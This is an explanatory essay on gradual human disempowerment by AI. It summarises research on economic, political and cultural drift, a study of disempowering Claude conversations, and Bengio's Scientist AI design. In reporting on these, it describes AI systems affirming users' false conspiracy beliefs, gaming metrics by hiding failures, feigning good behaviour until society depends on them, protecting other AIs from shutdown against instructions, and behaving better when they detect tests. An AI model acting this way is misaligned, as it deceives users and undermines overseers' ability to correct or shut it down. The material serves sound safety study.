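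1. Economies, states and cultures broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. People keep them that way partly through deliberate acts, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because none of them can run without human work and thought.
3. If AI takes over this work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
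4. These systems already reward some things that harm people, and AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. Economies, states and cultures affect each other, so when one drifts it can pull the others with it.
6. If they all drift far enough, people will be unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and perhaps even to stay alive. That would be an existential catastrophe.

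The first claim is modest. Kulveit and colleagues accept that governments have seized property, revoked rights and organised genocide. But they point out that even these governments needed people to carry out their orders and tended to collapse if they couldn't meet people's basic needs. *Gradual disempowerment*, a profile of the problem by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, adds that humanity has on balance become richer, longer-lived and more numerous.

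The argument relies mostly on the idea that people have been treated well partly because they were needed. This idea is hard to test because no large society has ever been able to do without its people, so the case for it depends on how plausible the mechanism is in each of the three domains.

### The economy

In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, the total value of what the economy produces. About 60% of GDP pays for labour, a share that Kulveit and colleagues describe as remarkably stable for over a century. The two figures overlap, since people earn much of what they spend by working. Farmers, lorry drivers and baristas supply a customer's coffee because they want to be paid, and they don't have to care whether the customer enjoys it. The customer can pay them because he or she also earns money.

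If AI does most of the work, most of the money now paid in wages will no longer go to workers, and companies will have less reason to make what workers want. Earlier machines also replaced workers, but each did a narrow task and left people the harder ones. A calculator did the arithmetic, for example, while a person decided what to calculate. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to do the harder tasks too, so displaced workers may have no harder job to move to.

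The pressure that led one firm to drop its human reviewers would also lead firms to replace other staff with AI. Employers pay payroll taxes and follow safety rules for human workers but face few such costs for AI. Students' expectations could also speed up the change. Those who think AI will soon do a job have less reason to train for it, so employers may run short of skilled people and turn to AI sooner.

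Owners and managers could also lose influence. 80,000 Hours imagines a company board that overrules its AI's advice and sees the share price plummet because the AI had the better strategy. The board still has all its legal powers, but overruling the AI has become very expensive.

### Culture

Kulveit and colleagues think of ideas, customs and stories as competing to spread from person to person. Some spread because they are useful, like a good recipe, and others because they exploit human weaknesses. Until now, they have all needed people to pass them on. This limits the harm they can do, because an idea that kills its followers, such as a sect's rule against eating, also loses the people who would spread it.

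AI can write stories, recommend them and learn from them, so an idea might spread without benefiting anyone. The paper's early example of a pattern spreading partly through machines is Sydney, an emotional and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and these texts became training data for later models. A few lines of prompting could then make another company's model behave like Sydney, though the harm was small.

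AI could also make culture change faster. A program can test thousands of versions of a message and keep the ones that hold people's attention. People gradually learned to recognise spam, but they may not have time to learn to resist messages that improve every day. Many people will welcome AI into their private lives because it offers more patience and affection than they can get from other people.

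The cultural mechanism is the least convincing of the three. As Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge, culture shapes what people want, so it is hard to tell when it has stopped serving them. Most media companies also still earn their money from human audiences, directly or through advertisers, and will have to please them as long as those audiences have money to spend. So how far culture drifts probably depends on what happens to the economy.

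### The state

Governments need people to pay taxes, fight wars and run offices. Kulveit and colleagues cite the historian Charles Tilly's argument that this need pushed states to become more responsive to their citizens. A state that wanted skilled workers and motivated soldiers had reason to build schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs police officers, who may refuse to fire on a crowd that includes their neighbours.

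Countries that live on oil money, which political scientists call rentier states, offer a partial test. Kulveit and colleagues cite research suggesting that these countries' governments come to depend less on their citizens. They collect little tax, so citizens have less reason to take part in politics, and they use the oil money to buy the loyalty of the army and the elite.

Norway is a counterexample, since it earns a great deal from oil and gas and is still a democracy. It was a democracy before it found oil, which suggests that strong institutions can survive a change in where the state's money comes from. Today's democracies would also have their institutions in place before AI paid for the state. But Norway still needs Norwegians to do most other work, so its example doesn't show what happens when a state hardly needs its people.

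### When wages stop paying for the state

An invented example shows which kinds of pressure would weaken. Suppose a state raises 100 a year, 60 from taxes on wages and 40 from taxes on companies. If AI then replaces most workers, taxes on wages might raise only 10 while taxes on companies that run on AI raise 90, so the state would still raise 100.

| Event | Effect on revenue when wages bring in 60 | Effect when wages bring in 10 |
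|---|---|---|
| Every worker strikes for a month | Falls by about 8.3 | Falls by about 0.8 |
| A third of workers refuse to pay tax | Falls by 20 | Falls by about 3.3 |
| Better schools raise wages by 10% | Rises by 6 | Rises by 1 |

The table is based on the assumption that a month-long general strike used to stop every business, costing the state a month's revenue (100 ÷ 12), while companies that run on AI would keep working and paying tax.

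Strikes would lose the most force, because they work by withholding something that employers and the state need. A few workers, such as the technicians who maintain data centres, might keep or even gain power. But they would be bargaining for themselves, and employers would have a strong reason to automate their jobs next.

When people pay less tax, refusing to pay it gives them proportionally less leverage. A government that loses a fifth of its revenue has to negotiate, but one that loses 3.3% can probably wait.

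The last row of the table covers what a government does when nobody protests. If the better schools cost 4 a year, the first state gains 2 by building them and the second loses 3. The second state's government may build them anyway if it cares about children, but it no longer has a selfish reason to.

People's power to refuse to fight depends more on the state's weapons than on its revenue. A state could get 90% of its money from AI companies and still need human soldiers, who could desert, refuse an order or overthrow the government. That power disappears only if machines can replace most soldiers and police. Automated surveillance would weaken it sooner, since a government that can predict a protest can stop it before it starts. Armies still employ hundreds of thousands of people, so this check on government remains for now. It may matter more than strikes and tax refusal, because people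 use it as a last resort.

Voting doesn't depend on revenue. Pensioners have no work to withhold and pay little tax on wages, yet political parties compete for their votes. So elections could still work after strikes had stopped working, as long as officials counted the votes and the losers left office. But losers leave partly because they expect strikes, unpaid taxes and disobedient soldiers if they stay. Without those threats, elections would depend on law, habit and the conscience of people in power.

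Elections could also matter less even if everyone respected the results. If politicians asked AI which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing laws meant, voters could replace every politician without changing much else.

### How the three domains affect each other

A healthy state might restrain a drifting economy, and a healthy culture might restrain the state, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that influence between these systems can also do harm. Tobacco companies, for example, used their money for decades to influence both governments and public attitudes.

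Attempts to repair one domain can also make another more dangerous. In the example above, the state could tax the AI companies and pay everyone a generous income. Nobody would be poor, but people would depend on the state for their living while the state barely depended on them. A government could then punish protesters by stopping their payments. A state that protects people from manipulative AI content has to decide what counts as manipulative, which gives it power over what they read. Giving voters more direct control over the state would make the state easier to influence through culture.

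These examples show that repair is risky, but influence can also help, as when governments eventually restricted tobacco. So Kulveit and colleagues also need the claim that incentives in all three domains push towards less human involvement. They have a good case for companies, which profit from AI and lobby against rules on it, and for states, which fear falling behind their rivals. They have less evidence for culture, where their example is that some people want to reduce the stigma of relationships with AI.

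### Relative and absolute disempowerment

People could lose influence while becoming richer. Suppose an economy produces 100 units of output, of which 70 go to things people want. It then grows to 1,000 units, of which 140 go to things people want. People can buy twice as much as before, but their share has fallen from 70% to 14%. The rest might go to computers and power stations for companies that mostly trade with each other. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. They compare it to the situation of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose art is in some ways more vibrant and more widely shared than ever, but who have little influence over the countries they live in.

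In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet their basic needs or lose basic freedoms. This could happen if AI companies outbid people for land, energy and raw materials. If people's incomes doubled but the prices of food, housing and heating quadrupled, people could afford only half as much of each. Entertainment might be almost free at the same time, so some parts of life would still seem prosperous.

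Permanent absolute disempowerment would clearly be an existential catastrophe. Relative disempowerment is harder to judge. Kulveit and colleagues regard it as an enormous loss of potential even if living standards never fall, because humanity could no longer direct resources towards its own ends. 80,000 Hours notes that some versions might look like a utopia, where benevolent AI manages society and people are happy, and that humanity might even choose this. But people would then depend on the AI staying benevolent, and would have no means to respond if conditions got worse.

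### Earlier versions of the idea

Kulveit and colleagues drew on several earlier accounts. In one, *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI researcher Paul Christiano explains why institutions might drift towards whatever is easy to measure. Trial and error can reduce the number of crimes people report, because a computer can count reports and learn what lowers them. It is much worse at reducing crime itself, which is harder to observe.

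Suppose a police force uses AI to reduce complaints. At first the AI recommends better patrols. When those stop helping, the easiest way to reduce complaints further is to hide the force's failures and discourage people from complaining. For a while, officials notice such tricks and choose better measures. Eventually the system becomes too complex for them to follow, so they need another AI to find the tricks, and they have to judge that AI by some measure too. Robodebt's managers made a simple version of this mistake when they judged the scheme by the number of reviews completed and the money saved.

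Christiano calls this "going out with a whimper" and contrasts it with a more violent ending. In that ending, developers keep the models that perform well in training, including any that want influence and perform well so that people will use them more. Such models might behave well until society was so dependent on AI that it couldn't recover if many systems failed at once. This scenario involves power-seeking, so it belongs to the agency view, but it is more dangerous in a world that has already delegated most of its work. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano said that people who had handed their work to 100 billion AI "employees" would have no other way to get it done, and that the AIs would be able to stop them from taking it back.

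Andrew Critch, another AI researcher, explains why fixing any single company or AI might not help. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), Critch imagines software that automates management. Companies that use it outcompete those that don't, and the most automated ones start to trade mainly with each other. Mining, construction and manufacturing companies eventually form a "production web" that needs no human workers or suppliers. They sell people cheap goods for years, so nobody can easily show in court that they do harm. In the end they use up or destroy things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

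Critch then retells the story with engineers losing their jobs before managers, and again with banks that automate themselves instead of being bypassed. The ending is the same each time, because whichever company automates next gains a competitive advantage. Critch compares this to a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, and it doesn't matter who is in front. Persuading the whole group to eat elsewhere may be easier than persuading one person to leave the group. Similarly, reducing the competitive pressure on all companies may work better than correcting them one at a time.

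The economic argument also raises the question of who would buy the goods if people had no wages. In the production web, the companies could buy from each other. But the real objectives of Critch's companies are in opaque networks that nobody fully understands, and their facilities are well defended. The story therefore includes AI with the wrong goals, not only obedient tools, even though no single AI plans a takeover.

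In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) adds that harms that build up slowly can end in sudden collapse. On this accumulative view, many smaller harms, such as disinformation, cyberattacks, mass surveillance and job losses, each leave society a little less able to cope with the next. Eventually a shock that a healthy society would have survived sets off failures that spread from one system to another, and civilisation collapses. The more usual view is that an existential catastrophe would be one decisive event, such as a superintelligent AI taking over.

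This account doesn't require AI to replace most workers, so it could apply to much weaker AI. It is also the hardest to assess. Kasirzadeh leaves it to other work to determine how much damage would bring society to the critical point. The collapse would also have to leave the survivors permanently unable to rebuild.

### Would the AI still have to be an agent?

Kulveit and colleagues write that people and institutions following their own incentives could cause people to lose control without any "agentic action by AIs". That is true if it means no AI has to plan to disempower anyone. But an AI that replaces an employee usually has to be an agent, because it must do the work as well as advise on it. If AI only gave advice, companies would still need people to act on it, and those people would still earn wages and could still strike. Companies might need far fewer people, since one person with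 good advice can do the work of several, but the economy could not run without them.

So the economic mechanism can work without power-seeking much more easily than without agents. The political and cultural mechanisms depend less on agents, because ministers mainly make decisions and journalists mainly produce text, and an AI can supply advice or text without being an agent. A minister who always follows such advice has given up control to a tool.

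### What people hand over to Claude

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for signs of disempowerment in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. They considered people disempowered to the extent that their beliefs were false, their value judgements weren't really their own, or their actions went against their values. A conversation rarely reveals whether this has happened, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for it. An AI rated each relevant conversation from "none" to "severe".

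Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude could seriously distort someone's picture of reality, made up 0.076% of conversations. At 100 million conversations a day, that would be about 76,000. In a typical example, Claude repeatedly confirmed a user's belief that spies or relatives were conspiring against them. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5% of those about health or society, and under 1% of those about software.

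Sharma and colleagues also found some evidence of actual harm. In 0.048% of conversations, users appeared to have adopted false beliefs, and some acted on them. In 0.018%, users had acted in ways they seemed to regret. Some had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude wrote, then told Claude "it wasn't me". The true rates are probably higher, because many people who regret following advice never go back to say so.

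To look for a trend, the researchers examined over 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. They couldn't identify the cause. The rise began around when Anthropic released new models, but it continued for months, and the people who give ratings may have changed. The rate also rose within the riskiest topics, so the increase wasn't only due to more people asking about personal matters.

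More than 95% of the AI's ratings were within one level of a human's, but that is a loose standard on a four-level scale. Some of the researchers work for Anthropic, and two others, Douglas and Duvenaud, also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*, so the study is not an independent test of that paper's argument.

A user becoming confused is also very different from humanity losing power. Someone who lets Claude write their love letters still has a job and a vote. Sharma and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the two could be linked because people working with AI may outcompete people working alone, even if the AI-assisted work reflects their own values less.

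Their definition also leaves out much of the dependence that matters most to the larger argument. Under this definition, someone who has forgotten how to navigate by the stars but has GPS is not disempowered. Yet control includes being able to do without a system, and a society that had forgotten how to run its farms or courts without AI would have lost that ability even if every citizen's beliefs were accurate.

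Users gave a thumbs-up more often to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment than to others. They were less positive when they had clearly come to regret an action, but they still approved of conversations that left them with false beliefs. This fits Christiano's worry. It is easy to count thumbs-ups but hard to measure whether a conversation did someone good, and a company that trained its models only on thumbs-ups could make them less good for users. A model that Anthropic uses to score answers in training neither strongly favoured nor reliably discouraged disempowering answers.

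### What experts expect by 2030

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts about 24 risks. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see each other's answers and reasons, and can then change their own. The study ran three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three. Each expert estimated how much harm the risks in their own field would do over the next five years.

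The average probability of a catastrophe from the centralisation of power was 18% if companies and governments took no new measures, and 11% if they took practical and affordable ones. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or something like a worldwide collapse of democracy.

These figures are weak evidence about gradual disempowerment. In centralisation, some people or organisations gain power over others, whereas Kulveit and colleagues fear that people in general will lose power. A $100 billion loss is also far short of an existential catastrophe.

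Another risk on the list, "loss of human agency and autonomy", is closer. It covers people delegating key decisions to AI and AI decisions that reduce human control. Experts did not consider it one of the five most severe risks, but they had very different things in mind when they rated it. One gave a 10% chance of catastrophe partly because of gradual disempowerment. Another was thinking of people who come to depend on chatbots for emotional support and then take their own lives. A third expected the risk to be neglected over the next five years, even though those years might be the best chance to prevent the worst outcomes.

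The estimates may be too high, because people who worry about AI are more likely to join such a panel, and specialists tend to give extreme events higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. They could also be too low for slow changes, because, as Saeri and colleagues note, a disaster with a death toll is easier to picture on their scale than a gradual social shift. A forecast that ends in 2030 is also of little use for judging a process that might take decades.

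Kulveit and colleagues suggest more direct measures, such as labour's share of GDP, the share of major company decisions that AI makes, and how much money AI spends without supervision. By their figures, labour's share had not fallen in any lasting way when they wrote, so the economic part of the process had not yet begun on a large scale. But labour's share may give little warning. In a simplified model they present, wages grow while AI takes over some tasks, then collapse before it has taken over all of them. If that is right, workers could be earning more than ever shortly before they lose their bargaining power.

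## Would people notice the loss and reverse it?

A loss of control that takes decades gives people many chances to notice it and change course. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, the researcher Tom Davidson argues that this makes it less urgent than a sudden takeover, because people will understand the problem much better once it has begun and will have powerful AI to help them respond. Fujimoto and Benz are less confident, because each loss of human control may be too small to detect until people have given up their authority.

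### Would people resist?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that Kulveit and colleagues and Kasirzadeh consider only feedback that makes the danger worse. In their scenarios, each harm weakens society further and hardly anyone fights back. Yet people have resisted new technology before, as when English textile workers, the Luddites, smashed machines in 1811 and 1812 and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, Hollywood writers went on strike partly to demand rules on AI. Jedlička expects more resistance because AI threatens highly skilled professionals who may be better placed to organise than the Luddites were. People who expect the most powerful AI to arrive may even act early enough to prevent it.

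The prospect of resistance is a good objection to the idea that human control would decline smoothly, but resistance can fail. Jedlička accepts that machine-breaking often had only short-lived effects, that a failed revolt can strengthen those in power, and that people whose jobs depend on AI companies may defend them. Disempowerment could also continue for a long time before unrest breaks out.

Strikes lose their force once machines can do the work. Hollywood's writers went on strike while the studios still needed their scripts. Conflict makes the future harder to predict, but it protects people mainly if it happens while employers and governments still need them.

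### Could people live off what they own?

People could lose their wages and still have an income. Davidson argues that if machines do all the work, the income goes to the machines' owners, who are people. AI could invest their money for them. If AI systems somehow earned money of their own, a government could tax most of it. It could use the revenue to give everyone a lump sum, make them invest it and let them spend only the returns. People's incomes would then not depend on a new political decision every year.

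In the discussion below Davidson's essay, Kulveit replied that property rights are only as secure as the state that enforces them. Wages now limit the damage when that protection fails. Someone with $100,000 in savings and a $50,000 salary can lose all the savings and still pay the rent, but someone who lives entirely on investments would have nothing left if they lost them. Owning something also doesn't guarantee control of it. Britain's tax office still collects money in the king's name, but the king has little say in how the government spends it. Another participant objected that English kings didn't lose their powers unnoticed, since Charles I lost a civil war and was executed.

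Ordinary people may also be unable to buy the most valuable assets. One participant pointed out that, at the time, most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. Even if such a company later sells shares to the public, the people who buy them will have missed its earlier growth.

Ownership could keep people comfortable, which would prevent much of what Kulveit and colleagues call absolute disempowerment, but it would be less effective at replacing the influence people get from their work. Davidson also accepts that, without redistribution, wealth would probably concentrate among the small fraction of people who own a lot of capital.

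### Would honest AI advisers prevent it?

Davidson finds it hard to see how the leaders of the main governments and AI companies, perhaps dozens of people, could lose power if developers learn to make AI that reliably does what its users want. Truthful AI would warn them if they were heading for disaster. The leaders would deal with each other repeatedly, so each could punish a broken promise, and AI could help them negotiate.

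Kulveit expects a government's AI to serve the government as an institution, whose interests may differ from those of anyone in it. Officials would then approve whatever the AI proposed. If the AI instead served the president personally, the country would be moving toward dictatorship. Davidson asks why the officials wouldn't foresee this and change the AI's instructions.

An honest adviser would have told each of the two firms that dropped their human reviewers to do so, since that saved money whatever the rival did. The adviser would also have told them that both would be better off if they agreed to keep their reviewers. But that advice helps only if the firms can make such an agreement and check that the other side is keeping it.

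Davidson describes why countries might fail to do this. Before one country's AI could trust a promise from another's, it would have to inspect the other AI's code and training data. The second country would refuse, because the inspection could reveal its secrets. People might also prefer AI that flatters them, as some user ratings of Claude suggest, and companies might stop selling honest AI. Davidson made this case to challenge the essay's own position and found it more convincing than expected, but still unlikely. Developers have to make AI truthful wherever people can check its answers, and it may then be truthful elsewhere too.

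### Could people take their decisions back?

People often delegate without permanently losing control. Chin and colleagues point out that control exists at different levels, so losing it at one level doesn't always mean losing it at a higher one. For example, a company that lets software plan its deliveries still decides what to sell and can replace the software. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore count disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to regain it. Even a long period without recovery doesn't prove that they have no way to regain it.

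*The many paths to permanent disempowerment* tries to show how the second condition could come true even if developers had learned to build powerful AI that shuts down whenever people ask. It describes eight routes. In one, so much depends on AI that switching it off would be catastrophic. In another, organisations that ever overrule their AI lose to rivals that never do. Countries might agree that they should all switch off their AI, but each would gain by letting the others go first. A law might also give AI systems a right not to be shut down.

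A recent case suggests how hard it is to remove an AI system. In February 2026 the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply chain risk in a dispute over limits on the military use of Claude. The Pentagon planned to remove all Anthropic products by the end of August but took longer because so many systems contained Claude, according to a Korean news report (정, 2026, *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*). On 11 September, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the Pentagon was close to moving its classified work elsewhere. It stopped using Claude in early October, more than a month after the deadline (Qué!, 2026, *El Pentágono deja de usar Claude de Anthropic*).

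The Pentagon took about eight months to abandon Claude, an AI model it had built into important systems, and replaced it with products from other AI companies. The case therefore gives only limited support to the view that dependence on AI is reversible. It doesn't show how long the Pentagon's analysts would have needed to go back to working without AI, or whether they could have.

### Does the slow route need agency after all?

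Davidson thinks the most convincing versions of gradual disempowerment either need misaligned AI or leave a few people in power. Davidson guesses that the disempowerment of everyone, with alignment solved, is about a tenth as likely as either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

Kulveit disagrees, partly because he uses "aligned" differently. He accepts that alignment would prevent gradual disempowerment if "aligned" means that AI protects the long-term interests of humanity. But if it means only that AI does what its developer wants and approves of, a developer could still order the AI to win a race that is bad for everyone.

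Misaligned AI could also gain power without seeking it. Davidson imagines AI systems that give their users a little of what they want and spend over 99% of the resources on worthless aims of their own. People voluntarily give these systems power anyway, because anyone who refuses to use them falls behind. Davidson doubts that this situation would last, since AI that was fairly well aligned could help researchers finish aligning it. AI that sabotaged this research instead would be the power-seeking kind that the agency view predicts.

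The most plausible versions therefore seem to need an agent, but that agent may be a person, as in the thought experiment where someone used a brilliant but aimless AI to seize power. Here, though, the winners may not have planned anything. They could simply own the right companies when everyone else's work loses its value.

### A model of leverage

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) uses game theory to examine the hope that people and AI will keep needing each other. Biologists call a relationship that benefits both partners a mutualism. Such relationships often break down when one partner stops needing the other. For instance, the United States lost most of its horses and mules after tractors and motor vehicles took over their work.

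In the model, people and AI divide a fixed amount of resources. In simplified notation, the result depends on three fractions:

- *n* is the share of resources that people need to be as well off as they were before AI.
- *d* is the AI's dependence, the fraction of its output that it would lose without people's help.
- *c* is the cost of conflict, the further fraction that people could make it lose if bargaining failed.

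The main theorem says that an AI that doesn't care about people will leave them better off than before only if

*d* + *c* > *n*

Such an AI gives up resources only to avoid a bigger loss. Suppose AI makes resources five times as productive in human hands, so people need only a fifth of them (*n* = 0.2). If the AI would lose half its output without people (*d* = 0.5), it gains by giving them that fifth. If machines later take over most human work and *d* falls to 0.05, it would still gain by doing so only if people could destroy more than another 15% of its output.

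The AI's capability doesn't appear in the formula, because a more capable AI produces more with or without people. But capability can affect *c*. Sabotage that destroys 30 units is a serious threat to an AI that produces 100 (*c* = 0.3) but a minor one to an AI that produces 1,000 (*c* = 0.03).

Even when the condition holds, people may get a bad deal. If they would suffer badly without an agreement, an AI with a strong bargaining position can offer them just enough to keep them working.

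Once people have no leverage, they depend on the AI caring about them. In one of Mohseni's formulas, with *n* still at 0.2, the AI must give human welfare more than 24% of the weight in its decisions when its capability is 1, more than 76% at 10, and more than 97% at 100. The exact percentages depend on the units, so only the trend matters. The trend depends on the AI having goals it can never satisfy, and on its uses for resources growing faster than people's.

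Competition between AI systems makes the loss of control harder to reverse, because a system that gives people nothing has more resources to spread with. Suppose caring systems give people 20% of their resources. If monitors catch half of the uncaring systems and confiscate 30% of what each one has, uncaring systems lose 15% on average. They still keep more than the caring systems do, so they take over.

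Mohseni assumes that as AI becomes more capable, it will need people less and people will be less able to harm it. But new kinds of work for people might keep appearing, in which case *d* would never reach zero. And an AI that neither needs nor cares about people might leave them alone if it has no use for what they own. The partnership would end, but people would be no worse off than before AI.

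Mohseni notes that if AI remains a tool, the other party in the model is whoever controls it. The model therefore applies without AI agency, even though the AI in it acts on preferences. The same condition then determines when the owners of AI have a selfish reason to share with everyone else. People also have leverage only if they control something the AI can't get elsewhere. A small group that controlled the supply of chips could stay secure long after most people had lost their leverage, because workers who can replace each other have to compete on price.

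The model fits less well if competition produces an outcome that nobody wants, which is the case that most concerns Kulveit and colleagues. Mohseni's method could treat a company or a state as the other party, with preferences of its own. But Kulveit and Davidson disagree about whether an institution can pursue something that none of the people in charge of it want.

### How could anyone measure the loss?

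Dependence on AI is easier to measure than humanity's influence over its own future. *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility* (2026) proposes tracking how many actions AI tools start and how often people override them. These figures are useful but ambiguous, because if people almost never override a system, they may have stopped checking it, or it may rarely be wrong.

*When Not to Automate* (2026) instead scores each job on how hard it would be to recover from a failure. Half the score depends on whether a manual backup exists, and half on how long the organisation can wait. A job with no backup that can stop for only an hour scores about 0.84 out of 1, and one with a backup that can stop for two days scores 0.15. But a backup may exist that nobody still knows how to use. A separate score divides the cost of restoring human oversight by €500,000 and is capped at 1, so a reversal that costs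 €500,000 gets the same score as one that costs €5 billion.

British financial regulators already go further by requiring banks to decide how much disruption to each important service would be tolerable, then show that they could stay within that limit in a severe crisis. Shelby (2026), in *The AI Resilience Gap*, wants firms to apply this to AI. One difficulty is that AI can fail without stopping. A lending model may keep scoring every application on time while its scores become less accurate because the bank has started serving a different kind of customer. So the bank must also decide in advance how inaccurate the scores can become before it treats the service as having failed.

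The most direct test would be to switch the AI off and measure how long people take to restore the service and what resources they need. Suppose a hospital's patients can safely wait six hours for their medicines. In the first test, the staff get the pharmacy running by hand in two hours. A few years later, after several experienced pharmacists have left, it takes them five hours, and in a later test it takes nine. Between the last two tests, the hospital lost the ability to take over safely, even if its AI never made a mistake. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a similar "reversibility threshold" for whole societies, beyond which institutions can no longer rebuild human skills by normal means, but does not specify where it lies.

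The hospital would have to run the test with people doing the work instead of AI. If it switched to another company's AI, as the Pentagon did, it would learn only whether it could change suppliers. It would also have to consider whether other hospitals could help. One hospital in trouble can borrow pharmacists from its neighbours, but if they all use the same AI and it fails everywhere, none will have pharmacists to spare. Testing a whole region at once would reveal this weakness, but it would also put far more patients at risk.

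## Can a highly capable AI be built without agency?

A hospital that can still run its pharmacy by hand can manage without its AI, but it can switch the AI off only if the AI doesn't resist. An AI without goals would have no reason to resist. Researchers have therefore long been interested in "oracles", very capable AI systems that only answer questions. Many early proposals relied on containment. Developers would build a superintelligence and then confine it so that it could affect the world only through its answers.

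Yoshua Bengio thinks the training usually proposed for oracles would make them dangerous. In an interview that 80,000 Hours recorded in April 2026, he said that an AI rewarded for accurate predictions has a reason to make the future easier to predict. It could lie so that people give it more computers, or it could set people against each other because a world without people would be easier to predict.

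LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit where Bengio is scientific director, wants to build an oracle that never acquires such a goal, a design it calls Scientist AI. Bengio and colleagues proposed it in 2025 as a tool for scientists, a check on other companies' agents and a safer way of doing AI research. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) give the fullest account of its central part, the Predictor, and try to prove that the Predictor would be safe.

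### Goals that nobody chose

The design is meant to prevent "implicit agency", goal-directed behaviour that the developers never specified and may not be able to see in the system's answers. Bengio and colleagues trace it to both stages of ordinary training. A model that learns to imitate human writing may pick up human drives, such as self-preservation. Developers then reward the model for answers people like, which favours answers that influence people over those that simply inform them.

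Bengio's example of an imitated drive is "peer-preservation", in which AI systems disobeyed instructions in order to protect other AIs from shutdown. He told 80,000 Hours that this is hard to explain as a way of earning rewards, but that people often protect others like themselves. His *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (2026) also discusses that year's incidents in which agents coordinated towards goals nobody had given them. The agents that sacrificed their own runs during the attack on Hugging Face fit this description, though nobody has established where that behaviour came from.

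AI companies try to train such behaviour away. Bengio doubts that this will keep working, because the most advanced models can often detect a test and may behave better during it.

### How the Predictor would learn

Scientist AI's design changes the training text. An ordinary language model trained on a page claiming the Earth is flat learns to write similar pages. For Scientist AI, a program would first turn the page into a record that a certain website made this claim on a certain date, which is true whether or not the Earth is flat. Only direct measurements, computation results and proven statements would enter the data as plain facts.

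Outside science and mathematics, almost all the data would be claims. To explain why someone made a claim, the Predictor must also estimate how likely the claim is to be true. Users can then ask whether a claim is true, whereas an ordinary model can only predict what a person might say about it.

Training pushes these estimates towards the Bayesian posterior, the probability that a statement deserves after one starts from a reasonable initial estimate and takes all the data into account. Suppose ten websites claim that a supplement cures colds, and the initial estimate is 10%. If the supplement works, there is a 90% chance that the sites would make the claim. If it doesn't, there is still a 60% chance, because the manufacturer pays them. The posterior is

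(0.1 × 0.9) ÷ (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.6) ≈ 14%

The ten claims have barely changed the estimate. Suppose a clinical trial then finds that the supplement works. That finding is 16 times as likely if the supplement works as if it doesn't, so the estimate rises to about 73%. A model that imitated the websites would have recommended the supplement from the start.

For harder questions, a second component, the Explainer, proposes intermediate statements that might help, like the steps of a proof. The Predictor gives each a probability and combines them into an answer that users can inspect. The ideal Predictor can still be wrong, but Bengio and colleagues call it honest because its answers depend only on the data and the initial estimates, not on the effects those answers would have.

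Training must also never reward the effects of the Predictor's answers. If developers kept whichever of two versions had been more accurate since its release, they might select the one whose alarming forecasts had caused the bank runs they predicted. They must instead compare the versions on a fixed set of past data, which neither could have influenced. Developers can add later events to the data for a new round of training, but only as ordinary records.

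Bengio and colleagues call this consequence invariance and define it by a symmetry. If two futures are equally likely given the past, swapping them must not change the training. In one of their examples, a marker starts at 0 and moves left or right one step at a time, and a published forecast can shift the odds. To steer the marker to 5, a system would have to push it right from 0. But left and right are mirror images, so a Predictor with this symmetry can't push the marker either way from 0. The protection is incomplete because the symmetry would still allow a system to hold the marker at 0.

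### One query and the guardrail

Even an honest answer can be dangerous, so ordinary software around the Predictor, called the scaffold, decides whether to release it. Suppose a user asks how likely it is that a certain recipe would produce a working bomb, and the Predictor's answer is 90%. The scaffold then asks the same Predictor how likely a deadly attack is if the user receives this answer, and how likely it is if the user receives nothing. Suppose the estimates are 0.2% and 0.01%. The guardrail compares the logarithms of the odds:

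ln(0.002 ÷ 0.998) − ln(0.0001 ÷ 0.9999) ≈ 3.0

If the designers have set the threshold at 0.1, roughly a 10% increase in the odds, the scaffold withholds the answer. Bengio says society should choose the threshold, because it represents how much risk people will accept.

The designers can describe the harm in ordinary language. Some other approaches to provably safe AI require a mathematical definition of harm, which Bengio considers essentially impossible for harms involving people and society. If a description is ambiguous, the Predictor should account for the dangerous meanings, which makes the scaffold more likely to withhold the answer.

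### What does the safety theorem prove?

With unlimited computing power, training would end at the exact posterior. Real training stops earlier, so the Predictor will make errors, and these might happen to let a harmful plan through. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the odds of a chosen harm by more than a set limit, compared with never answering anything. They then group all possible Predictors by their training score, so that those in each group are about equally far from the posterior. The theorem is

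probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor ≤ *C* × *R*

Here *R* is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training, when the network's settings are random. *C* is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If at most one Predictor in a billion is dangerous before training, and training makes dangerous ones at most 1,000 times as common, the probability is at most one in a million.

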